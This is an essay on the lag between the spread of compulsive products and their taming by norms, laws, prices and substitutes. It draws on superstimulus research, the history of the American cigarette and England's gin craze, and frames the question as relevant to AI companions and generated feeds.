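# How long societies have taken to adapt to compulsive technologies, and what that implies for AI

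## What a compulsive technology is and what it means to tame one

A compulsive technology is a product or design that many people keep using more than they want to. The usual examples are cheap gin, cigarettes, slot machines and endless social media feeds. The customs and laws that limited such products have tended to lag behind their spread, sometimes by decades. The length of that lag matters again because of AI companions, which are conversational AI systems that people use for a continuing emotional relationship, and feeds of software-generated posts and videos.

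In *The Acceleration of Addictiveness* (2010), the programmer and startup investor Paul Graham observes that hard liquor, cigarettes, heroin and crack are all concentrated forms of less addictive things that came before. They come from the same technological progress that improves solar cells, in which people find ways to make things do more of what we want. We call the result an improvement if we "want to want" it; otherwise we get something we like too much. Societies slowly develop "antibodies", customs that turn a normal habit into a seedy one, which took on the order of 100 years for cigarettes. Because technology is accelerating, Graham expects new addictive things to arrive faster and existing ones to grow more addictive while people are using them, as the internet did for him. Unless customs also start to form faster, he argues, people will be less and less able to rely on them, and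 each person will have to work out alone what to avoid.

Graham uses "addictive" loosely, applying it to both crack and the Facebook game FarmVille. He says English has no proper word for something people like too much, though biologists have a word for part of that idea.

### Superstimuli

A superstimulus, or supernormal stimulus, is an artificial stimulus that triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural thing it imitates. The idea comes from the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen, who offered nesting birds plaster eggs of various sizes and markings. Small songbirds whose eggs were pale blue with grey dapples preferred to sit on a bright blue dummy with black polka dots, even though it was so large that they kept sliding off.

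Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends used the method in a gull colony on the island of Terschelling in the 1950s and 1960s. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* recounts that he decorated about two hundred fake eggs, made others that were square or gigantic, and replaced real eggs with them to see which the gulls would retrieve. Spots and colour made little difference. Gulls ignored flat eggs and had little interest in square ones, but they worked hard to recover a big egg-like object with rounded corners. The usual explanation is that a bird responds to a few simple features which in nature belong only to eggs. Real eggs never came in absurd sizes, so the response did not evolve an upper size limit.

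Later accounts have oversimplified some of this work. Textbooks cite another of Tinbergen's experiments, in which herring gull chicks pecked at model beaks, as proof that the chicks prefer a red patch. *Tinbergen revisited*, a 2009 replication, points out that in the original data the chicks pecked more at a black one. This doesn't affect the egg results, but it is a reason to be wary of neat accounts of these experiments.

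Among human products, the idea applies fairly well to food. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* repeats the psychologist Steven Pinker's example of strawberry cheesecake, which combines the sweetness of ripe fruit with the fats of nuts and meat at concentrations no Neolithic diet offered. Some laboratory evidence supports this. In the experiments reported in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, intense sweetness took precedence over cocaine, and the researchers speculate that heavily sweetened drinks may act on people as supernormal stimuli.

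The concept of a superstimulus fits drugs less well. Heroin doesn't look or taste like an exaggerated version of anything. It acts on the brain directly, so "a false signal of a fitness benefit", a phrase quoted in *Neuroscience of Internet Pornography Addiction*, describes drugs better than the comparison with an oversized egg. Many superstimuli are also harmless. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* counts dolls, teddy bears and certain cartoon characters among them, and *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* extends the idea to art. Few people have trouble putting down a teddy bear, so the concept helps explain why a product attracts people but not whether they will struggle to stop. Unlike songbirds sitting on polka-dotted eggs, as far as anyone knows, people also have views about how long they want to do something, and the definition of a compulsive technology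 depends on those views.

### Wanting and liking

People sometimes keep doing something more than they want to, partly because the drive to seek an experience ("wanting") and the pleasure taken in it ("liking") are separate processes in the brain, and one can change without the other. The psychologists Robinson and Berridge review the evidence for this distinction, much of it from their own research, in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024).

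In the 1980s most researchers thought dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, was the source of pleasure. Berridge and colleagues tested this on rats, whose faces show enjoyment of sweet tastes much as human infants' faces do. The researchers destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions. The rats never again voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, yet they still made the normal expressions of enjoyment when sugar solution reached their mouths. Stimulating the same dopamine systems made rats pursue food harder but show no more pleasure in eating it. In another experiment, researchers stimulated a connected region, the amygdala, whenever a rat encountered a rod that gave it a mild electric shock. Rats normally avoid such a rod after a touch or two, but these rats climbed over a barrier to get back to it.

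Robinson and Berridge theorize that repeated use of a drug makes vulnerable people's wanting system over-responsive to anything associated with the drug, for months or years, while their liking for the drug stays flat or declines. A ten-year study of drinkers fits this theory. Those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it remained high and stable. There is also evidence from outside drug abuse. Up to 45 percent of Parkinson's patients who take medicines that stimulate dopamine receptors directly may experience strong new urges, which can grow into compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use.

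Some researchers instead explain addiction mainly by relief from withdrawal, others by habit or weakened self-control, and Robinson and Berridge accept that all of these play a part. They developed their theory for drugs and later extended it to binge eating, gambling and pornography, based on brain-imaging studies. Applying it to social media feeds is plausible but extends it further.

A person can still resist the urge. Robinson and Berridge mean a compulsion that works through choice, unlike Aristotle's, in which a person is as helpless as someone carried off by a wind. A smoker may turn down nine cigarettes and accept the tenth, and may still respond to a price rise or a threat.

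"Wanting" in the laboratory sense is the urge, whereas the "want" in "more than they themselves want to" is a considered preference, roughly what Graham means by wanting to want. A product is merely popular when people feel like using it and, on reflection, are content with how much they do. It is compulsive when many of its users regularly follow the urge against their considered preference. Users saying that they would like to use it less, or that they have tried to cut down and failed, is better evidence of compulsion than sales or hours of use, which can be high in both cases. Falling enjoyment is another sign, though the drinkers in the ten-year study show that a product can be compulsive without it.

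### Coffee, a novel and heroin

Coffee is popular and mildly habit-forming, but it is not compulsive by this definition, because most drinkers don't seem to want to drink less than they do. Many get a headache if they skip their daily coffee, but Robinson and Berridge find that withdrawal is neither necessary nor sufficient for compulsive use. Cocaine, for example, causes only weak withdrawal. Custom has also set times and places for drinking coffee. The historian David Courtwright, in *Limbic Capitalism Has Been Driving Addiction for Hundreds of Years*, uses the coffee break as the model of light, beneficial use when describing electronic media. If a good survey found that a large share of drinkers wished to cut down, coffee would count as compulsive.

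A novel that keeps someone up until three in the morning doesn't meet the definition of a compulsive technology, even if the reader is sorry at seven. The definition requires that people keep using a product more than they want to, and a novel ends. The reader then goes back to normal hours, usually glad to have read it. A serial that starts its next episode automatically is a harder case, because it could turn the same pleasure into a nightly pattern that the viewer would rather not have. This is why the definition covers designs as well as products.

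Heroin easily passes the test, although most people who try it don't become addicted. Robinson and Berridge estimate that 25 to 40 percent do. A dialogue that Courtwright wrote to present both sides of the food-addiction debate, excerpted on the book site Rorotoko, puts the share under 20 percent for crack or heroin. Since hardly anyone would call heroin merely popular, "many" must mean enough people to matter rather than most users. Those people may also account for most of the business. In an interview with Damage Magazine, *What is Limbic Capitalism?*, Courtwright says that the heaviest 10 to 20 percent of customers provide the vast majority of revenue in nearly all such trades. An average over all users can therefore look healthy even when the people in trouble are no better off.

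### Four means of taming

A society tames a compulsive technology when it lastingly reduces harmful use, or confines use to accepted times, places and amounts. Taming does not require abolition. For some products, confinement is the only realistic aim. Courtwright told Damage Magazine that a heroin user can leave the old neighbourhood and friends, but nobody can give up food, and that it is now very hard to lead a normal working life without digital technology.

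A society can tame a compulsive technology by four means, alone or together: social norms, laws, prices and substitutes. A social norm is a shared rule of conduct that people uphold through approval and disapproval, without the state. For example, a friend may ask "Is everything OK?" when someone scrolls through a phone at a restaurant table, a remedy Courtwright credits to Nir Eyal, who lectured companies on building habit-forming products. A law is a rule that the state enforces, such as a minimum age for buying cigarettes. A higher price leads people who are free to buy a product, and want it, to buy less of it. If cola becomes more expensive, for example, a shopper may buy four cans instead of six. A substitute satisfies the same urge with less harm, as vaping does for a smoker who switches.

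These categories overlap in practice. A legislature sets a tax, but the tax changes behaviour through price, so it makes sense to classify a measure by how it affects the user. Prices can also change without a law. A substitute may become a problem of its own. According to Courtwright, public health people loved vaping until the e-cigarette company Juul used social media influencers to reach people in their mid-teens.

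The effects of norms and laws are especially hard to separate. Graham argues that the laws against smoking could not have passed if customs had not already changed. Courtwright tells a story for Rorotoko that fits this order. In 1978, Australian activists founded a group to deface cigarette billboards with mocking graffiti. At one Sydney billboard in 1983, a cheering crowd joined in while the police looked on without intervening, and in 1992 the government outlawed nearly all tobacco advertising. Courtwright credits the mockery. It may have helped, but many other things could have contributed over those fourteen years, and a law can also lead people to disapprove of what they used to tolerate. Courtwright thinks blanket prohibitions have worked badly because organised crime steps in, while combinations of taxes, age limits, advertising bans and similar measures have had some success. When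 several measures are introduced together, it is difficult to tell which of them tamed the technology.

### Cultural lag and limbic capitalism

In 1922, long before Graham's essay, the American sociologist William Ogburn gave the name "cultural lag" to the idea that customs trail behind technology. He argued that material conditions change first, and the customs, laws and institutions that suit them follow, sometimes many years later. One of his examples was forestry in the United States, where felling trees freely had suited a small population in a country full of woods. By Ogburn's reckoning, the country needed a serious conservation policy by about 1875 and got one only after 1904, a lag of at least a quarter of a century.

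Ogburn offers a reason for the acceleration that Graham takes as given. Inventions are new combinations of existing elements, so, as the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* explains, the number of possible inventions grows with the stock of earlier ones, and the accumulation tends to be exponential. Ogburn also treats the delay as the time between two dates, but admits that both were hard to fix in the forestry case. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* reports that critics attacked the concept as subjective, which is understandable, since somebody has to judge when the old customs stopped fitting. The adaptation lag of a compulsive technology, meaning the time from its arrival to its taming, has the same problem, because its length depends on which dates one chooses.

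In Graham's essay, addictive products come out of progress in general, almost as a by-product, whereas Courtwright argues that companies have deliberately invented, refined and marketed them since the late nineteenth century. Courtwright calls this "limbic capitalism", after the brain system that deals with pleasure, motivation and long-term memory, and defines it as a "technologically advanced but socially regressive business system" whose industries encourage excessive consumption and addiction, often with help from governments and criminal organisations. If Courtwright is right, customs need time to grow and also face opposition from firms that profit from heavy use and can spend those profits on resisting limits.

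Courtwright's history also includes reversals, which Graham's image of antibodies doesn't suggest. Between roughly the 1870s and the 1930s, reformers in many countries won drug treaties, prohibition statutes and laws against gambling and prostitution. Courtwright tells Damage Magazine that a reaction in favour of commercial vice began in the 1930s and has prevailed ever since. Some of the reformers' victories didn't last, and a fall in harmful use has to last before it counts as taming.

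## When the lag starts and ends, tested on cigarettes

A product arrives and comes under control in stages, so the adaptation lag has no single start or end date. Six dates that a historian can look up divide the process into parts: first sale, mass use, first public alarm, first binding rule, peak use and lasting decline. The time to the first alarm shows how long people took to notice a problem, and the time to the first rule shows how long a government took to act. Peak use and lasting decline show when the response, or something else, began to have an effect. These intervals can differ by decades for the same product.

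Each date also requires a choice. A product may be on sale long before many people use it. The first alarm may be about the wrong danger. A legislature may soon repeal the first rule. The first rule that worked is then a better marker, but somebody has to judge what worked. Peak use can mean the most use per person or the largest share of the population using the product, and we can tell a lasting decline from a dip only in hindsight. The American cigarette is a good test because the records go back to 1900 and it is Graham's own example of a lag "on the order of 100 years".

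### Six dates for the American cigarette

American firms were selling hand-rolled cigarettes by about 1870. James Bonsack of Virginia patented a rolling machine in 1881, and James Duke began using it at his family's factory in Durham, North Carolina, in 1884. A skilled worker rolled three or four cigarettes a minute, according to NCpedia's *The Bonsack Machine and Labor Unrest*, and one machine could in theory match 48 workers. Other companies held back because the machine often broke down and they thought customers preferred hand-rolled cigarettes. By 1888 machines had replaced all the hand rollers. Cheap machine-made cigarettes were the ones that eventually reached most of the country, so 1884 is a more useful starting date than 1870.

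Mass use came much later. Americans smoked only 54 cigarettes per adult in 1900, enough for about one adult in seventy to smoke ten a day, according to *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999* (1999), a review by the CDC, the federal public health agency. Graham writes that cigarettes spread like an infectious disease through a previously isolated population, but they spread slowly at first. Americans still chewed more tobacco than they smoked, and smokers mostly preferred pipes and cigars, the historian Cassandra Tate explains in *Antismoking Movement Before 1950*. *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014), a report from the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief spokesperson on public health, describes the cigarette as the dominant form of tobacco for only a century, which puts the change around 1914. A convenient marker for the start of mass use is 1917, when the United States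 entered the First World War and soldiers began to receive cigarettes in their rations, though this date could be wrong by several years in either direction.

The first alarm about cigarettes came early and was mostly about the wrong dangers. In January 1884 the *New York Times* warned that cigarettes had begun the decadence of Spain and might ruin the Republic. The temperance workers, religious leaders and health reformers who campaigned against cigarettes mainly feared that smoking led to alcohol, morphine and crime. Some also believed, correctly, that smoking was addictive, caused heart disease and emphysema, and harmed anyone who breathed the smoke, but organised medicine took little interest until the 1950s. If the alarm has to rest on strong evidence, a better date is 1950, when researchers published five studies within nine months that associated cigarettes with lung cancer in men,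 as Thun recounts in *When truth is unwelcome*.

The first binding rule also came early. In March 1893 the Washington State Legislature made it a misdemeanour to make, buy, sell or give away cigarettes, punishable by a fine of up to $500, up to six months in jail, or both. It repealed the ban two years later. Tate lists fifteen states that passed such bans between 1893 and 1921. Idaho's legislature repealed its ban in the session that passed it, North Dakota's lasted thirty years, and Kansas was the last state to repeal, in 1927. The First World War had made cigarettes seem manly and patriotic, and alcohol prohibition had cost the states tax revenue that cigarette taxes could replace. Only minimum ages for buying cigarettes survived the 1920s.

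These bans seem to have had some effect while they lasted. *Early Cigarette Prohibition During War and Peace* (Fung, Hoehn-Velasco and Pesko, 2025) counts sixteen states with bans and finds that repeal increased the number of people who started smoking before the ages of 20 and 25 by over 13 percent. The estimate comes from comparing states that repealed their bans at different times, using a 1950s survey of veterans. The men were recalling habits from decades earlier, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

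The next candidates are federal. In 1964 an expert committee reported to the Surgeon General that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Congress responded in 1965 by requiring cigarette packets to carry a label saying only that smoking "may be hazardous". The same law barred the Federal Trade Commission from new action against cigarette advertising for four years, and observers at the time thought the industry had accepted the label in exchange.

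A ban on broadcast advertising followed in 1971. Since 1967 regulators had required broadcasters to balance cigarette advertisements with antismoking messages, and annual consumption had fallen from 4,197 cigarettes per adult in 1966 to 3,969 in 1970. Once the advertisements went off the air, broadcasters no longer had to run the messages, and consumption rose. Better candidates for the first rule that worked came in 1973, when Arizona restricted smoking in some public places and federal regulators made airlines seat smokers separately. Both were weak, but they began the series of rules that eventually moved smoking out of shared indoor spaces.

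Peak use is easier to date. Consumption peaked in 1963 at 4,345 cigarettes per adult, or nearly twelve a day, counting nonsmokers. In 1965, 42.4 percent of adults smoked. Consumption fell in 1964 and then fluctuated. It has fallen in every year with data since 1973, so the lasting decline dates from that year. It was 2,261 per adult in 1998 and about 1,200 in 2012.

Nobody could have been sure of this in 1973, or even in 1999. In its review that year, the CDC worried that adult smoking had stopped falling in 1990 and that smoking among high school seniors had risen to 36.5 percent by 1997. The decline later resumed. In the newest federal survey, 9.1 percent of adults smoked cigarettes in 2025, with a margin of 8.6 to 9.7 percent (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, 2026, *Early Release of Selected Estimates*). A Gallup poll put the figure slightly higher, at 11 percent, which matched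 that poll's record low (Brenan, 2026, *U.S. Marijuana Smoking at Record High, Cigarettes at Low*).

Cigarettes are therefore tamed in the sense used here, although more than 20 million American adults still smoke them. That conclusion does not extend to nicotine. Using federal data for 2023 and 2024, Agaku (2026) finds that 18.8 percent of adults used at least one tobacco product, a category that includes e-cigarettes. Youth vaping is also a newer problem, and its lag has to be dated separately. The length of the lag depends as much on whether the product is defined as "the cigarette" or "inhaled nicotine" as on the choice of years.

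### How long the lag was

| From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Machine production, 1884 | First state ban, 1893 | 9 |
| Machine production, 1884 | Lung cancer studies, 1950 | 66 |
| Machine production, 1884 | Peak use, 1963 | 79 |
| Machine production, 1884 | Lasting decline, 1973 | 89 |
| Mass use, about 1917 | Lung cancer studies, 1950 | about 33 |
| Mass use, about 1917 | Peak use, 1963 | about 46 |
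| Mass use, about 1917 | Lasting decline, 1973 | about 56 |
| Lung cancer studies, 1950 | Lasting decline, 1973 | 23 |

Graham's figure holds up if the lag starts with the machine and ends when smoking became disreputable. In 2010 he wrote that this had happened in the previous twenty years, so it began around 1990, about 106 years after Duke adopted the machine. If the lag instead ends when consumption had fallen to half its peak, soon after 1998, it is about 115 years.

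Those totals include more than thirty years before cigarettes came into mass use. The time from mass use to lasting decline was about 56 years. This is probably the better interval for comparing products, since most of the harm, and most of the pressure to do something about it, comes after many people have taken a product up. The choice of interval matters a good deal when using cigarettes to forecast the lag for something else, because a product that reaches most of its users within a few years of going on sale won't have the slow early decades that account for much of Graham's hundred years.

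The table also omits the lag from mass use to the first rule, which is negative because Washington State banned cigarettes about 24 years before mass use. States repealed the last bans in the 1920s, just as women were taking up smoking in large numbers. A short lag before the first rule is therefore poor evidence that a society has adapted.

### Harm latency

Some of the delay was unavoidable because lung cancer from smoking has a long harm latency, the time between exposure to something harmful and the appearance of the harm. The review *This is not a pipe* puts the gap between the spread of cigarettes and the lung cancer epidemic at about 25 years. The surgeon Alton Ochsner remembered a lung cancer autopsy from 1910, when he was a medical student, because the disease was so rare. A few decades later he was seeing many patients with it. Among American men, the death rate from lung cancer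 rose from 4.9 per 100,000 in 1930 to 75.6 in 1990, although cigarette consumption had peaked 27 years earlier.

Latency delays the evidence as well as the deaths. The 1950 case-control studies compared the smoking histories of patients with those of similar people who didn't have the disease. Such a comparison isn't possible until there are enough patients. If mass use began in about 1917 and the disease followed some 25 years later, strong evidence from human patients was unlikely much before 1942.

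By that standard, researchers were not especially slow. The physician Isaac Adler suggested a link between smoking and lung cancer in 1912, according to *Maintaining momentum*, a history of lung cancer in the United States. In 1928, two researchers in Massachusetts found that most of their patients with cancers of the lung, lips, cheeks and jaw were heavy smokers. According to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, German scientists published case-control studies in 1939 and 1943, but English-speaking scientists seldom cited them until much later, partly because of the war.

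Latency accounts for perhaps 25 of the 33 years between mass use and the 1950 studies, though both the starting date and the 25 years are approximate. The war and reasonable scientific caution probably explain some of the remainder. Doctors suspected they were merely getting better at diagnosing lung cancer, and those who accepted that the disease was becoming more common could blame road tar, exhaust fumes or air pollution.

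A more alert society might have learned of the danger sooner from animal experiments. Angel Roffo had shown that tobacco tar caused tumours in animals before a better-known American experiment on mice in 1953. But such results leave room for argument about whether people respond in the same way. Alertness alone wasn't enough. In 1901 the Anti-Cigarette League of America claimed 300,000 members, mostly schoolchildren, but the lung cancer epidemic had not yet happened, so the League couldn't cite it as evidence.

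The compulsion itself had no such latency. Newspapers and campaigners were writing about "cigarette fiends" while the product was still new, and the League ran clinics that painted smokers' throats with silver nitrate so that smoke would make them sick. Yet the 1964 committee classed smoking as a habit rather than an addiction. It relied on a 1957 World Health Organization definition, and according to the Surgeon General's history, scientists were also reluctant to describe so many ordinary people as addicts. No Surgeon General declared cigarettes addictive until 1988. Definitions and social attitudes caused those decades of delay, since researchers could at any time have studied people who were failing to quit.

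### Doubt paid for by the industry

The tobacco companies deliberately added to the delay. In December 1953 the heads of the major companies met and, with advice from the firm Hill & Knowlton, agreed on a joint response to the cancer studies. They set up a research organisation, published a "Frank Statement" nationwide professing their commitment to public health, and hired a prominent scientist, Clarence Cook Little, who publicly questioned the evidence. For decades the companies denied the harm, attacked the studies and paid for research intended to draw attention elsewhere. They also sold filtered and low-tar cigarettes as an apparent remedy, but many smokers compensated by smoking these more intensely and covering the ventilation holes in the filters.

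The timing lets us separate this delay from latency. *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* dates scientific proof of the link to 1954, months after the executives met. In June of that year, the American Cancer Society announced results from a cohort study, which follows people over time and counts who falls ill. Among 180,000 older men, heavy smokers were dying of lung cancer at 5 to 16 times the rate of similar nonsmokers. After that, a shortage of patients to study was no longer the main obstacle. The campaign can explain some of the 19 years between proof and lasting decline, though not the scarcity of evidence before 1953.

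Public opinion barely changed for the first twelve of those years. In a 1954 Gallup poll, 83 percent of Americans had heard or read that cigarettes might cause lung cancer, and 41 percent believed it. In a 1966 Harris poll, after the 1964 report, 40 percent called smoking a major cause, 27 percent called it a minor one, and the rest were unsure. The two questions differed, so the comparison is loose. In another 1966 survey, more than 60 percent of smokers agreed that the link was "not yet proved" because it was "only based on statistics", which was also the industry's argument. More than half of smokers thought most people wouldn't be convinced until the industry admitted the harm.

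Doctors give some idea of what might have happened otherwise. By 1954 most of the physicians surveyed in Massachusetts, smokers included, believed heavy smoking might lead to lung cancer. Nationally, the share of physicians who smoked fell from 60 percent in 1949 to 30 percent in 1964. Over much the same period, the public's consumption rose every year except 1953 and 1954, when the cancer findings first got wide publicity. Physicians were smoking the same addictive product, so addiction alone doesn't explain why everyone else was slower to quit. The comparison is imperfect, though, because doctors could read the studies themselves and some had watched patients die of lung cancer.

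Several other things held the public back. Smokers had their own reasons for disbelief. In a 1950s survey, better-educated smokers were more sceptical of the evidence, while better-educated nonsmokers were more likely to accept it. Magazines depended on cigarette advertising, and a sample of major ones cut coverage of smoking and health by 65 percent in the years after the broadcast ban. The American Medical Association wanted the votes of tobacco-state congressmen on other issues and did not take a clear stand for more than two decades. Some scientists sincerely doubted that observational studies could prove causation. In 1959 a group of leading public health scientists reviewed these objections and concluded that nobody would dispute such evidence about a new product that lacked hundreds of millions of addicted users and a large industry skilled in persuasion.

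So the industry's campaign probably added years to the lag, but no one can say how many of the 19. It may also have slowed the decline after 1973. When a Japanese study in 1981 linked other people's smoke to lung cancer, the industry arranged for critical letters to the journal that published it and ran newspaper advertisements attacking the findings.

### Did customs change before the laws?

Graham accepts that legislation did much to change smoking, but thinks customs had to change first. The early bans partly support this. *Social Reformers and Regulation* (Alston, Dupre and Nonnenmacher, 2000) finds that reformers succeeded where they faced little opposition, either because few voters smoked or because no local cigarette industry had jobs to protect. The laws matched local custom when they were passed, and didn't last once the war had made smoking respectable. The effect that Fung and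 colleagues found suggests that the laws also had some influence independent of custom, though not enough to keep them in place.

The federal laws of 1965 and 1971 fit Graham's argument badly. Congress passed the 1965 labelling law when consumption was close to its peak and fewer than half of Americans regarded smoking as a major cause of lung cancer. But labels and advertising rules constrain companies, and smokers can ignore them, so such laws don't need much support from custom. The industry had also seen some advantage in the label. Graham's claim is more plausible for laws about where people may smoke, because those require millions of people to change what they do in front of others.

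Opinion did come before those laws. In 1970, 58 percent of men and 72 percent of women who had never smoked agreed that smoking should be allowed in fewer public places, and more than three-quarters of people who had never smoked found it annoying to be near a smoker. Arizona acted in 1973. But people who had never smoked made up less than half of adults, and these figures don't show that their opinion was new. They may have disliked smoke for decades and put up with it out of politeness. Graham remembers that his parents didn't smoke but kept ashtrays because guests expected them.

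The laws of the 1970s were also mild. Minnesota required no-smoking zones in buildings open to the public, and federal regulators confined smokers to the rear 20 percent of seats on interstate buses. By 1983, after a decade of such rules, 82 percent of nonsmokers told Gallup that smokers should not smoke around them, and 64 percent of smokers agreed. Stricter laws followed. The number of communities restricting public smoking almost quadrupled between 1985 and 1988, to more than 300, and Congress banned smoking on short domestic flights in 1988 and on nearly all domestic flights two years later.

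Private irritation among nonsmokers therefore came first, followed by mild laws, a change in public manners, and then strict laws. Graham is right about the flight bans, which many smokers supported by then. But the earlier laws probably helped create that support by giving nonsmokers a rule to cite and getting smokers used to going elsewhere to smoke.

The sequence doesn't prove this, because other things were changing too. In 1986 both the Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences concluded that other people's smoke could cause lung cancer, which made smoking around others a health issue as well as a matter of manners. Cigarettes also became more expensive in the 1980s, and the CDC estimates that a 10 percent price rise reduces demand by about 4 percent. A law that covers a whole country's workplaces at once, like Ireland's, is a cleaner test than the American rules, which were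 introduced piecemeal over thirty years in towns, in states and on planes.

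## Distilled spirits and the question of what did the taming

American smoking fell while laws, prices, medical knowledge and manners were all changing, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. England's gin craze, a surge in spirit drinking in the first half of the eighteenth century, allows more comparison because Parliament passed three major laws against gin within 22 years, ranging from a modest licence fee to near-prohibition. By the early nineteenth century Americans were drinking cheap whiskey on an even larger scale, and they then cut their drinking by more than half before the first wave of state prohibition laws.

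### How gin escaped the rules for beer

English monasteries, apothecaries and private households had made spirits since the late Middle Ages, but spirits were expensive, and people mostly took them in small doses as medicine. The everyday drinks were beer and ale. Gin was far stronger than either, and soon after 1700 it became cheap as well. Brown (2023), in *Liquid Bewitchment*, quotes a pamphlet of 1736 on how a small quantity made people drunk "almost in an instant". Someone who drinks beer all evening gets drunk gradually and has time to stop, but a gin drinker could swallow the same amount of alcohol in a few minutes. The word "gin" also had a broader meaning than it does today. Contemporaries used it for any cheap spirit distilled from domestic grain, according to *Faith in Numbers* (2011), a study of the period's statistics on drinking.

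Parliament was largely responsible for the low price. England went to war with France in 1689 and banned French brandy. In 1690 Parliament passed an act to encourage distilling from English grain, and the London distillers lost their monopoly, so almost anyone could enter the trade. Duties on beer and ale rose after 1688 while duties on spirits stayed low, as Wigan Local History's *The Gin Acts, 1729-51* explains. Landowners had reason to approve because distillers bought their grain.

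England already controlled drink by licensing alehouses, inns and taverns, but nobody needed a licence to sell gin. History News Network's *The Intoxicating History of Gin* quotes the historian Patrick Dillon as saying that a seller needed only a cellar, a garret or a wheelbarrow. Grocers, barbers and pawnbrokers sold gin alongside their usual business. In 1726 a committee of magistrates in Middlesex, the county around London, estimated there were at least 6,000 sellers, and in some parishes one house in five was a gin shop.

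The shops encouraged fast drinking. They had few chairs, so customers drank standing up and soon made room for others. They also served drinks across a counter, an idea that Brown says they borrowed from other retailers. In older drinking places, staff had fetched each drink from a cellar or storeroom.

Gin's compulsiveness, in the sense used here, is harder to establish because nobody asked drinkers whether they wanted to drink less. Most of the testimony comes from magistrates, clergymen and pamphleteers, and some of it is prejudice against the poor. London Museum's *Drinking to destruction* points out that critics also accused the poor of laziness and a taste for luxury. Still, some accounts describe people selling whatever they owned to keep drinking, and a writer in 1751 said that habitual drinkers were "never satisfied but while the glass is at their noses". Given what we now know about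 alcohol, it seems reasonable to believe that many of these drinkers were drinking more than they wanted to.

According to History News Network, the historian Jessica Warner puts yearly consumption of cheap spirits at just over a third of a gallon per adult in 1700, almost double that in 1720, 1.3 gallons in 1729 and 2.2 gallons in 1743. Consumption was much higher in London. London Museum cites a 1723 estimate that Londoners drank a pint of gin a week each, or six and a half gallons a year.

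### Three gin acts

Middlesex magistrates were blaming gin for vice and debauchery by 1721, and Parliament passed its first act against gin in 1729. Retailers had to buy a £20 annual licence, and spirits carried a duty of 5 shillings a gallon. The act had wide exemptions and no effective means of stopping illegal sellers. Landowners, worried about their grain sales, got the act repealed in 1733. The government was meanwhile encouraging distillers to produce for export, which conflicted with its efforts to restrict gin. Domestic production rose from 3.8 million gallons in 1730 to 6.4 million in 1735.

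The act of 1736 came close to prohibition. It raised the duty to 20 shillings a gallon and the price of a retail licence to £50, which only two sellers ever paid. Informers could earn £5 by reporting illegal gin shops, and crowds attacked the informers. After riots in 1737, the government ordered magistrates to enforce the act, and prosecutions rose sharply in 1738. According to Wigan Local History, ministers cared much more about open defiance of the law than about gin. Once the disorder was over, the magistrates did little. Consumption dipped and then rose again. In 1743 Parliament replaced the act with lower duties and a 20-shilling licence because it needed money for a war. Consumption per adult peaked the same year.

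By 1749 London reportedly had more than 17,000 gin shops. In 1751 a House of Commons committee blamed gin for a rise in robbery and murder, and several large towns petitioned for action. The novelist Henry Fielding and the artist William Hogarth both campaigned against gin. Hogarth's print *Gin Lane* shows a drunken mother letting her baby fall.

The resulting act of 1751 was much milder than that of 1736. Its drafters consulted the distillers first, and it met little opposition in the Commons. It raised the duty moderately, raised the licence fee to £2, and allowed only people who paid rent and local taxes to sell spirits. Courts could transport a seller overseas for a third offence. The English drank 8.5 million gallons of spirits in 1751, 5.9 million the next year and 2.1 million in 1760, according to Wigan Local History.

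### Law, harvests or cheaper beer

Those figures make the third act look successful, and many accounts treat it that way. History Today's *End of the Gin Craze* says it "finally succeeded where previous legislation had failed". Brown credits the whole series of laws between 1729 and 1751, which he calls "increasingly effective".

Warner, Her and colleagues (2001) doubt this. *Can legislation prevent debauchery?* combines qualitative evidence with time-series analysis, a statistical method used here to work out how yearly consumption of distilled spirits from 1700 to 1771 rose and fell with factors such as taxes and real wages (what a wage could buy). They found that each of the three major acts, including the 1751 act, worked only in the short term, and that consumption rose again soon afterwards. They think this is consistent with the state's limited means of enforcing laws locally, and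 say that the 1751 act succeeded "by accident rather than by design". In their account, consumption declined only after large numbers of people had experienced the worst effects of spirits, which would make the gin craze a case of learning from visible harm.

Other accounts suggest that the accident may have been that poor people could no longer afford as much gin. Poor harvests made grain, and therefore gin, more expensive, while rising food prices and falling wages left less money for drink. History Hit's *What Was the Gin Craze?* attributes the decline to these economic pressures and doubts that the legislation mattered. London Museum and the University of Victoria attribute it partly to the economic pressures and partly to the legislation.

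The drop in 1752 doesn't settle the question because, according to Warner and colleagues, every major act had some effect at first. The size of the drop is also uncertain. History Hit reports that production fell from 7 million imperial gallons to 4.25 million, or 39 percent, while the figures above show a fall of 31 percent. The starting figures agree if the 8.5 million above are wine gallons, an older and smaller measure, but the 1752 figures still differ. The low consumption figure for 1760 is even weaker evidence of the 1751 act's effect, because the government temporarily banned distilling from domestic grain in the late 1750s.

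The decades after the harvests recovered provide better evidence. Brown describes a steady decline in gin drinking later in the century. If the craze had ended only because grain was expensive, cheaper grain should have revived it. Something else must have helped to keep gin drinking down, and the higher duty and tighter licensing of 1751 are obvious candidates.

Gin drinking may also have fallen because people switched to beer. Wigan Local History, which otherwise gives the act considerable credit, says that the rapid growth of brewing and a falling price of beer "undoubtedly contributed". A falling beer price is hard to reconcile with the harvest explanation, since brewers also need grain. But both explanations could hold if beer became cheaper relative to gin, and a higher duty on spirits would have helped cause that.

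Most likely, hardship ended the craze in the 1750s, and duties, licensing and beer then kept it from returning. That would make the role of the 1751 act real but secondary. Warner and colleagues suggest that a generation had also seen enough of gin to be wary of it, which is possible but difficult to detect in consumption figures. The harm had not disappeared. London Museum reports an estimate from the end of the century that spirits caused one in eight deaths among adults over 20. Nobody could have measured that reliably at the time, but the estimate suggests that people still regarded spirits as a serious danger.

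### The revival of the 1820s

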